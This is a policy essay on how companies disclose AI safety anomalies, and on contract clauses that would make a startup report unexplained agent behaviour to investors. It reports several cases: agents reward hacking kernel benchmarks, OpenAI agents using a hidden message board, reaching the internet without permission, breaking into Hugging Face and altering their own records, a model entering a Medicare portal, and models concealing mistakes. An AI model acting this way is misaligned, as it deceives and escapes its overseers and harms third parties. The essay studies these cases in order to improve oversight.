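Nothing in these accounts suggests that Sakana knew about the fault and hid it. The company seems to have overlooked an anomaly because it looked like good news. Engineers who have just seen a hundredfold gain are not inclined to look for a fault. But a tester keeping a log would have had reason to record the wild disagreement between the two benchmark runs as an unexplained result.

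Suppose 1 kernel in 100 really is a hundred times faster, and another 5 seem that fast only because they exploit the test. Then one in six of the apparent hundredfold speedups is real. The rarer true breakthroughs are, the more likely a spectacular result comes from a broken test. An investor could therefore ask a founder about the company's best result ever and how the engineers checked it.

If the pessimistic explanation of InvoiceCo's false records is right, its agent has the same kind of fault as Sakana's system, because it gets credit for work it did not do. Outsiders could examine Sakana's kernels, but InvoiceCo's server logs are private. If Sakana had made its claim only in a pitch deck, a fund might well have invested before anybody reran the test. The quick correction is better evidence that publishing checkable results works than that founders are candid.

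### Startups that reported the problem themselves

Other developers have reported the same problem without outside prompting. Wafer, a startup whose website announces a $4 million seed round, described a case in January 2026. Its agent had written a kernel that appeared to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch but was reading garbage from memory. The kernel passed Wafer's tests until the company added a check for consistent output. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) says that every team doing this work has such a story, and that each unexamined case erodes trust in the benchmarks.

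*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, also describes "reward hacking" as common in this kind of work. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score without doing the intended task. The model in this paper sometimes copied the reference answer instead of writing its own, so the researchers added strict rules to catch this.

These disclosures were fairly easy to make. The engineers understood the fault and had a check that caught it, and their readers were mostly other engineers, who would think better of them for finding it. InvoiceCo has no explanation or fix for its anomaly, and its customers work in accounts departments. Wafer's post shows that a young company will publish a problem it has solved, but not that it would tell an investor about one it hasn't. Startups that keep quiet leave no public record, so a few candid blog posts can't show how common candour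 is.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
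| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders handling it don't know about the message board |
| 11–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that somebody has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
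| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility, having notified Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report |

OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after the first warning signs. For most of that time, the people who had seen the signs and the people who could have acted on them were on different teams. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

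OpenAI's speed in speaking up at the end is hard to interpret because Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the break-in and was investigating it. OpenAI may well have spoken up just as promptly if nobody had noticed the break-in, but we can't tell from this case.

OpenAI also gave access to two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's report. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions its researchers had given the agents and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's account includes specific lines of code.

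OpenAI set limits on what the outside investigators could examine. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the problem. Mission Local says they could look at events from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini says the period began on 7 July. Neither period includes late May, when staff first saw something odd. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, praised the investigators' report but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". So nobody independent has yet explained why the warning didn't reach the right people, which is what other companies could learn most from. OpenAI says it is still reviewing that question.

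OpenAI's published timeline has 16 entries, and none records when its directors or investors found out. Including that date would have been useful after the 2023 dispute, in which former directors complained about what they hadn't been told, because it would show whether the directors knew before the public did.

### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

California treated OpenAI's disclosures as voluntary. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law. His office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Neither statement gave much detail.

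*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives a fuller explanation. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, so only the fourth, on models that deceive their developers, could apply. That category also requires materially greater catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought would be the hardest condition to meet. They were also unsure about deception, but they wrote in July, before METR and Redwood reported that agents had altered records of their own actions. That finding makes deception easier to argue but does not affect whether the catastrophic risk condition was met.

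They also object more generally that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event points to a greater danger, until someone investigates. A law that requires a report only after those questions are answered will miss most safety anomalies.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked California to strengthen the law after the break-in.

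### Cases that came out later

Two other incidents reflect less well on OpenAI. In one, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. The public learned of this from a group of researchers and from Reuters, which reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

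Similarity to an earlier case is a poor reason for leaving one out, at least for someone trying to measure a risk. If InvoiceCo told its investor about the 6 false records but not about 9 similar ones the following week, the investor would know what the fault was but underestimate how often it occurs. But a company that published every repeat would soon overwhelm its readers. It could instead describe each type of problem once and keep a running count.

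In the second incident, a research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to the agency that runs the portal to 10 September, 84 days later. Those dates alone don't show how long OpenAI had known about the access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found that the government was responsible for some of the later delay.

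After the wiki story, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents does not fit neatly into either category.

On 16 September, OpenAI released rules for disclosing safety incidents, together with six new cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how the rules work. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, will take longer. OpenAI says it leans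 towards publishing when it is unsure how important a case is, and that it may issue a first notice before it has finished investigating. Employees who think a case should be published but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

These deadlines are much tighter than most companies would accept, and nobody required OpenAI to set them. But they are firmest for the cases that matter least to outsiders. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both involved third parties, so under the new rules they would probably have gone onto the slow track, which has no fixed deadline. There is a decent argument for delaying publication, since the details of a break-in could help the next attacker if they come out before the victim has repaired its systems. But that doesn't justify delaying a private warning, for which a company could easily set a deadline of a day or two.

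The six cases also show how long a company can take to notice its own anomalies. In the earliest case, in October 2025, a model uploaded material to a public file-hosting service without asking the user. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If that is accurate, nobody noticed the October upload until mid-March 2026 at the earliest, and the public learned of it some 11 months after it happened. A deadline of six business days does little to prevent such delays if it can't start until someone looks for the anomaly.

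### Anthropic's system cards and prospectus

Much of Anthropic's disclosure has come through system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe how it behaved in testing. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports a search of public documents for detailed accounts of agents misbehaving, mostly in real use. The search found 24, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.

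The count mainly reflects how much each company documents, so Anthropic having the most incidents doesn't mean its models are the most dangerous. A language model did the searching, and it may have missed some smaller developers. Similarly, when an investor compares two startups, the one with the longer list of odd results may have run more tests or kept better records. An investor who marks it down for this will encourage other founders to keep shorter lists. The compilers also received 2 incidents from companies that wished to remain anonymous, so some developers will evidently disclose more when they can't be identified.

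Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta also publicised incidents in which their models had got into other organisations' systems, but only after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in. This looks a little like the unravelling that economists predict. The news could also have prompted both companies to search their own logs, which would be just as useful.

Anthropic's prospectus is a rarer kind of evidence because the company can be liable for what it tells investors there. But investors mostly can't tell from even a long list of risk factors which of the possible events have already begun.

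In August, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR, which later gained access to internal data, concluded in November that the report had understated the acceleration. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

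METR published that assessment on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it reached this conclusion "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing doesn't prove that METR prompted the amendment.

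Faster research gives engineers less time to explain safety anomalies before the next model replaces the one they are studying, though it isn't an anomaly itself. Unlike InvoiceCo's false records, it is news that many investors would welcome, so Anthropic had no obvious financial reason to play it down. A quantity that is changing quickly is also easy to underestimate by accident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but a buyer of the shares has to choose between the company's account and METR's without being able to check that evidence.

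### What listed companies say in their filings

Two studies from late 2026 compare AI incidents with what listed companies told the SEC. Chincholikar and Chawla, in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, looked for 307 incidents in company filings over the following year. Companies specifically identified 4 of them, or 1.3%.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies' filings had ever mentioned the types of risk involved in their AI incidents. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident.

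| Did the company's filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Incidents seldom changed what companies wrote in their filings. In 1,049 cases, the company had not previously mentioned the type of risk involved, and it added that risk to its next filings in only 99 (about 9%). Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves, which is consistent with the 1.3% in the other study.

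Companies mentioned the type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but the filings of its parent company, Alphabet, contained no matching risk. The lost traffic probably had little effect on Alphabet's finances.

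The omissions don't show that anyone broke the law, because companies have to disclose only material risks and many of the incidents in these databases would not qualify. Allmendinger and colleagues accept this and argue that the law should also cover harm to people other than investors. Their opponents reply that such harm eventually reaches investors through fines, lawsuits and lost sales. The 2% figure suggests that companies don't expect it to reach investors, at least when the harm is spread across a whole society.

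The measurements have weaknesses too. Language models did most of the sorting in the larger study, although they agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. The result also depends on how finely one divides the risks. Using 7 broad categories instead of 24 lowers the share that companies never mentioned from 50% to 42%, and counting any mention of harm from AI lowers it to 26%.

Even the 67% overstates how much companies disclose about safety anomalies. Two people who checked a sample of the matches agreed that nearly all were valid, but almost half of the valid ones relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. If InvoiceCo were publicly listed and wrote that its AI "may produce errors", the study would probably count the false records as a disclosed type of risk. Both studies also start from incidents that were already public, so they can't detect anomalies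 that never became known outside the company.

### Whether listing improves candour

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of listed companies naming AI among their risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Many of the warnings were generic. About a quarter of all the companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, which suggests that some lawyers now routinely add a paragraph on AI.

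The history of cybersecurity warnings suggests that AI risk disclosures may tell investors little. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies which warned about cyberattacks used to be more likely to suffer one later, so investors could learn something from the warnings. After the SEC issued guidance on these warnings in 2011, companies began to include them regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened. Companies also have a selfish reason to warn early and vaguely, since another study the paper cites found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk.

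Mine safety disclosure is a better precedent. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial filings. A safety record describes what has happened at a particular mine, so a lawyer can't copy it from a competitor's filing. The equivalent for an AI company would be the number of unexplained results it has logged and how many of them remain unexplained.

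Going public therefore probably makes companies more candid about what could go wrong, but does little to make them more candid about problems their engineers have recently seen. Neither filing study includes a comparison with private companies, which may well be less candid. Anthropic's investors can at least compare its August report, its prospectus and the amendment, while InvoiceCo's investor will have only a slide deck and the founders' assurances.

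### From OpenAI to a company of 20 people

Large developers see far more anomalies than startups. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million tasks. A developer whose agents complete ten million tasks a day would see it about ten times a day, but InvoiceCo, with 50,000 invoices a month, would see it about once every 20 months. The large developer also has specialists who can look for a pattern across many cases, whereas the startup has only one log entry to examine.

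Outsiders also watch large AI companies closely. Hugging Face noticed the break-in, researchers found the edits to the German forum, and reporters and legislators then kept asking questions. Hardly anybody is watching a startup with 20 employees. OpenAI may be willing to publish partly because it expects such incidents to become public anyway, and InvoiceCo's founders have no reason to expect that.

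A small company can less easily blame poor internal communication for failing to tell investors about a problem. At OpenAI, a team saw warning signs that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about. In a company of 20, the person who ran the test probably talks to the chief executive regularly. If the investor doesn't hear about the 6 false records, the most likely explanation is that somebody decided not to mention them.

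Large AI companies' disclosures can still help a startup directly, because most startups build on one of those companies' models. In one of OpenAI's six cases, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. If InvoiceCo's agent runs on that model, it becomes more plausible that the agent has learned to record checks it skips, and less plausible that the cause is a harmless timeout. The head of engineering should read that case before writing to the board, and a well-prepared investor will have read it too.

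## Writing a duty to report anomalies into a financing

Hardly anyone outside InvoiceCo is watching its agent, so a new investor will probably hear about odd results only if the founders volunteer them or the deal requires it. Lawyers can write a duty to report them into the due diligence request, warranties, information rights, board terms and employee protections. None of these costs much. But investors want to be free to act on bad news, and founders who know this will be slow to share it.

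### Before the money arrives

The cheapest measure is for the fund's lawyers to add a request to the due diligence list. They ask for every open entry in the engineers' log of unexplained results, the entries closed in the past 90 days with the reason for each, and the number of test runs over the same period. An engineer can export this in an afternoon, and the fund might pay an outside engineer $5,000 to read it. A written request also has more legal force than a question on a call, because under the standard American contract the company promises that it has provided whatever investors requested.

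InvoiceCo's lawyer may object to showing the log because the fund could back a competitor next year. The fund can address this by asking for the log only after both sides have signed the term sheet, and by reading it on InvoiceCo's own screen. A founder who wants to hide something has easier ways to do it than objecting, such as keeping no log, keeping a second one, or closing the awkward entries the week before the fund reads it. The fund therefore also needs the number of test runs. If a company has logged only two unexplained results in 40,000 runs, either its agent is unusually reliable or its log is poorly kept.

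The fund can then ask for a warranty that, apart from listed exceptions, InvoiceCo's engineers know of no behaviour affecting payments, permissions, records or monitoring that they cannot explain. Drafting this takes a few hours. The company's lawyers will resist because forgetting to list one exception would be a breach. The fund's lawyers may also object, since every departure from the standard form slows the closing. They would also have few examples to copy. Even for the sale of a whole company, *M&AI*, a guide from the law firm Foley Hoag, recommends warranties covering legal compliance, ownership, data and maintenance, but not unexplained behaviour.

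Founders could evade the warranty with a vague exception, as they could with the British warranties on AI. The contract can prevent this by allowing only exceptions that state the number of test runs, the number of failures and the date of the first failure. It should also list the person who runs the tests among the people whose knowledge counts as the company's.

### Between rounds

A warranty describes the company on the day it is given, and InvoiceCo may replace its underlying model a month later. An information right can cover the time until the next round. Every quarter, investors would get the same four numbers as the directors: how many anomalies were logged, how many were explained, how many are past their deadline, and the age of the oldest. They would also get prompt notice of any anomaly that passed its deadline. With a decent log, this takes about an hour a quarter. The clause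 has to override the company's usual right to withhold confidential information, or the founders will use that right to avoid reporting.

Some of the resistance may come from the fund. An investor who knows about an unexplained fault may have to disclose it before selling shares, and some would rather not know. Existing investors also benefit from a high price in the next round, so they may keep the reports to themselves. InvoiceCo could promise now to show the last four reports to whoever leads that round.

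Direct access to the testers is more intrusive. One outside director, with a technical adviser, would have the right to read raw results and talk to test staff without the founders present. This might take a day each quarter, and the adviser might cost $10,000 a year. Founders will complain that an outsider is managing their staff behind their backs, and they have a point if an engineer uses the meeting to reopen an argument about the product. The director should therefore be able to ask questions and read results, but not give instructions. Ending the arrangement should require the investors' consent, because a founder-controlled board could otherwise abolish it at its next meeting. It is harder to prevent founders from coaching testers, and testers who like the founders may play down problems without being coached.

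Employees need a way to reach a director or the lead investor without being punished. Anonymity is of little use in a company of 20, where everybody knows who ran the test, so financial protection would work better. The engineer in the earlier example risked losing $200,000 of unvested shares. InvoiceCo could promise that those shares vest in full if it dismisses the engineer within a year of a report made in good faith. This costs nothing if the engineer stays. Founders will worry that somebody about to be fired will file a report to keep their shares, so the promise could exclude reports made after a dismissal notice. The promise still wouldn't stop a founder from giving the engineer dull work until they resigned.

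### A model clause for InvoiceCo

Venture funds have put expectations about conduct into term sheets before. Pandian and Dunbar describe a term sheet in which The Westly Group, a venture firm, expects companies to adopt recruitment processes that reach underrepresented groups. InvoiceCo's clause would have to be firmer than an expectation. The clause below is an illustration, and a lawyer would need to fit it to the rest of the contract.

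> **Illustration: unexplained agent behaviour**
>
> 1. *Trigger.* This clause applies when InvoiceCo's engineers log agent behaviour, in testing or in use, that affects payments, permissions, records or monitoring and that they cannot explain. Behaviour counts as explained when the engineers can make it appear and disappear.
> 2. *Deadline.* If the behaviour is still unexplained 14 days after the first log entry, InvoiceCo will report it to the Investor within two business days. Two days before any closing, InvoiceCo will report every unexplained entry, whatever its age.
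> 3. *Contents.* The report will state the number of runs, the number of times the behaviour occurred, the possible causes and the worst harm the engineers cannot rule out. InvoiceCo will keep the raw results for two years.
> 4. *Protection.* A complete and timely report does not by itself allow the Investor to lower the price, withdraw or withhold a payment. The Investor may withdraw if an engineer whom both sides accept confirms a fault that would seriously damage the business.
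> 5. *Limit.* Paragraph 4 does not cover behaviour that InvoiceCo logged before the term sheet and left out when the Investor asked for the log.
> 6. *Warnings.* Nothing in this contract stops either side from warning affected customers or a public authority.

InvoiceCo's testers found the false records six weeks before closing, so the fund would hear about them just under four weeks before it paid. The two sides would have to sign the clause along with the term sheet and make it binding, because most of a term sheet isn't binding and an investor can usually walk away from it.

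The founders could evade the trigger by not logging anomalies, so the fund should also have access to testers and the right to request logs. The fund could evade paragraph 4 by withdrawing and blaming the market. A fee would discourage this; for example, the fund might pay the company's legal costs if it withdrew within 30 days of a report and no fault had been confirmed. But those costs, a few hundred thousand dollars, would be small compared with $40 million, so the founders would still depend largely on the fund's good faith.

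### Why the protection matters

In the earlier example, with a 10% chance that the fault was serious, disclosing was better for the founder only if the round still had more than about an 84% chance of closing. Disclosure cut that chance from 95% to 70%. A clause would therefore have to restore a little over 14 of the 25 lost percentage points, saving nearly six in ten of the deals that disclosure would otherwise have ended.

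Paragraph 4 could achieve this even though it lets the fund withdraw when the fault is serious. Suppose the engineers always find the cause before closing, and the fund withdraws every time the fault is serious but otherwise behaves as if it had heard nothing. The round then closes in 95% of the harmless cases, or 85.5% of all cases. Reporting is worth about $43.5 million to the founder on average, compared with $43.0 million for silence.

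The advantage is only $500,000, but under these assumptions reporting is the better choice for the founder however likely a serious fault is. A founder who reports a serious fault and loses the round still has $5 million, while a serious fault that stays hidden eventually leaves the founder with nothing. If earlier investors' liquidation preferences took the whole $5 million, the advantage would disappear. If the fund stayed and the engineers repaired the fault, the advantage would grow to about $4.8 million.

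The fund gives up less than it seems to. If a hidden serious fault would wipe out its $40 million, a silent founder costs it $4 million on average, and its right to withdraw is no help because it never hears the news. But investors have sensible reasons to refuse the clause:

- The cause may still be unknown on closing day. The fund would then have to pay $40 million with the same 10% risk, and would later have to explain to its limited partners why it had gone ahead knowing about the problem.
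- A fund that trusts its own checks may expect to find the 6 runs anyway and negotiate a lower price. In the earlier example, a 17% chance of discovery was enough to stop silence from paying.
- Founders could put off testing until the fund had signed, since the price would no longer depend on the results.

A right to postpone closing by 30 days would help if the cause of an anomaly was unknown, provided InvoiceCo had enough cash to wait. The fund could discourage late testing by insisting on seeing the results of a test of an agreed size before it signed the term sheet.

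The two sides could also agree on a limited price cut. The founder in the example still gains from disclosure if the shares lose less than about 10% of their value and the round stays as likely to close. Lowering InvoiceCo's valuation from $200 million to $190 million would give the fund about 21% of the company instead of 20%, and would reduce the value of the founder's shares by about 6%. An investor who can't accept a fixed price might accept this cut. If the contract restored the old price once the founders found the cause of the anomaly, they would also have a reason to find it quickly.

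### Outside checkers at Anthropic and OpenAI

An investor could more easily promise not to withdraw if someone independent had checked the agent. The largest AI companies began to allow closer outside checks in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

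OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of these pilots.

| Assessor | Developer | Staff and time | Main limits on what it can publish |
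|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks, for the November assessment | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, starting in early December | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

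A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to justify its redactions to METR's November assessment. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide the full report and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also tell readers when a finding depended on redacted evidence. An investor would want any outside tester to have the same right, because readers can't allow for missing evidence they don't know about.

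OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than its chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that Sam Altman pledged in September to give employee-level access. Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. However, Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take complaints directly to that committee. Direct access to the testers would let InvoiceCo's outside director receive findings and complaints in much the same way.

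### A lighter check for a startup

InvoiceCo could probably afford an evaluation as large as METR's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. If InvoiceCo had to pay $10,000 per person per week, 2.5 people for eleven weeks would cost $275,000, or 0.7% of the round. But good evaluators are scarce, and few would want to spend eleven weeks on invoices.

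A reviewer can find weak evidence just by reading documents. METR (2026), working mostly from documents, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the evidence in the report did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. An investor should refuse to give InvoiceCo a veto, because if no report appeared, the investor couldn't tell whether InvoiceCo had blocked bad news or the tester was late.

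For InvoiceCo, one engineer could do the test in two weeks for about $20,000. The engineer would read the log, run 1,000 invoices and compare every recorded check with the server logs. At a fault rate of 0.6%, the engineer would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one false record. The engineer should test the version that customers use, because the founders could otherwise supply a specially prepared one.

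The test must also cover the whole agent. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, warns that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. InvoiceCo's false records may come from a timeout in that software, so an assessment of the model alone by METR or Apollo could not rule out a fault in the agent.

Somebody must also choose and pay the tester. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, which rules out an engineer from one of InvoiceCo's existing funds. The company and the new investor could split the fee and receive the same report on the same day. If several funds were considering the round, they could share one test, which would reduce each fund's temptation to leave the checking to others.

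InvoiceCo would reasonably want to keep its customers' names and its prompts out of the report. It could copy the rule that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo's agreement, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on confirming what employees said would be a poor one to copy, because the founders could keep a remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Anomalies often first come up when a tester mentions in conversation that something looked odd.

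### Limited partners, pledges and insurers

Funds may not ask for any of this unless somebody pushes them. Voluntary commitments have been easy to get. Axios (2023) reported that 35 investors signed up when Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of founders and investors, launched its AI commitments in November 2023. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler later reported more than 100 signatories and expected them to look for detailed testing protocols, risk forecasts and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a product.

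There is much less evidence that investors act on such commitments. Signatories may do better than the investors in Reframe's survey, fewer than half of whom covered responsible AI in due diligence. But no signatory appears to have published how many startups it tested, or whether it ever declined a deal because of the results. The written commitments in Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* go further, calling for vigorous monitoring throughout an investment, but they mainly address the risk that adversaries and criminals might exploit the technology.

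In theory, limited partners have more power than signatures do. Fehlinger reports that an initiative on responsible technology has reached over 80 of them, which together manage more than $6 trillion. Reaching an institution may only mean a conference or workshop, and most of that money is probably not in venture capital. Pandian and Dunbar also heard that some limited partners are afraid to press fund managers because they might lose their place in the next fund.

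There are a few signs of use. Pandian and Dunbar describe a venture firm, Fin Capital, that uses ten environmental, social and governance criteria in making its final decisions. Their examples are a code of ethics, a responsible manager and an estimate of the carbon footprint, and InvoiceCo could meet all of these without anyone reading a test log. Pandian and Dunbar saw very little evidence that the largest venture firms were doing anything substantive, but they wrote before most of the recent interest in AI.

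When a limited partner commits money to a fund, it could ask for a side letter in which the fund promises to propose an anomaly clause in every AI deal and to report each year how many founders accepted it. The fund will object that a competitor without such a promise looks friendlier to founders. It could also propose the clause and drop it at the first complaint, but the annual count would reveal that.

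Buyers of companies often take out insurance that pays them if the seller's warranties turn out to be false, which gives insurers a financial reason to investigate. Foley Hoag reports that underwriters for these policies have begun to check how target companies use AI, which is better evidence of use than a pledge. They have also begun to exclude some AI risks from cover. An insurer has little reason to ask about a risk it doesn't cover, so the spread of exclusions could leave buyers with fewer outside checks. Venture rounds seldom use this insurance, so InvoiceCo's founders might not meet such an underwriter until they sell the company.

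InvoiceCo is more likely to buy insurance against customers' claims. The engineers estimate customers' losses at $12,000 to $250,000 a month, or about $144,000 to $3 million a year. An insurer that can't narrow a range this wide will probably price for the top of it or exclude the fault. InvoiceCo would then save money by finding the cause and showing the insurer its evidence. Shared incident data would help too, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists insurance pricing among the uses of incident reports. Until insurers have such data, they can't do much to reward a candid startup.

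### Private clauses and public reporting

Under the model clause, InvoiceCo would report the 6 false records to one fund. Investors normally promise to keep what they learn confidential, so InvoiceCo's customers, the developer of the underlying AI model and other startups that use it might never learn of them. If 50 startups built on the same AI model and each saw the same unexplained fault 6 times, nobody would have all 300 cases to study.

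Laws could require developers to report such cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that developers of the most advanced models report near misses as well as harm, including those in training, testing and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and checks that developers fix what went wrong and share the lessons. The brief points to gaps in existing law. For instance, OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but European rules did not require an independent investigation.

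| | Clause in a funding round | GovAI's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any startup that signs | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What starts the duty | An unexplained log entry | An incident or near miss |
| Who learns of it | The investor | Public authorities, with lessons for other developers |
| Who can enforce it | The investor | Public authorities |

GovAI's proposals are better for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. No investor can compel an independent inquiry on behalf of the public, and a fund that owns part of the developer may not want one. The clause is more useful for InvoiceCo, because rules for advanced developers would not apply to a company that builds on somebody else's model. The clause also requires a report earlier. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines a near miss as an event that could have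 caused real harm but did not. Somebody has to recognise the possible harm before reporting a near miss, and engineers who don't understand an odd result may not be able to.

GovAI also wants governments to try safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting candidly and early. Paragraph 4 of the model clause does the same for reports to investors. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement, under which pilots can report an unintentional violation to NASA, which is not their regulator, and generally escape a penalty if they do so within ten days. Critics may worry that a safe harbour will protect careless companies, so the protection should cover reporting and not the harm itself.

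*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, combines protection with a financial incentive. It suggests that developers make an upfront payment and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. InvoiceCo's fund could copy this by holding back $1 million of the $40 million and releasing $250,000 with each quarterly report. The founders would then send all four reports, but the money alone wouldn't make the reports informative.

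Paragraph 6 allows the fund to warn customers or an authority, but the fund has little reason to, since a warning could reduce InvoiceCo's sales and the value of the fund's own shares. A stricter version would require InvoiceCo to tell affected customers and the developer of the underlying model when it tells the fund. Customers are best placed to limit the damage, but the founders would fight this requirement harder than anything else in the clause, because customers can leave at once and have promised nothing in return.
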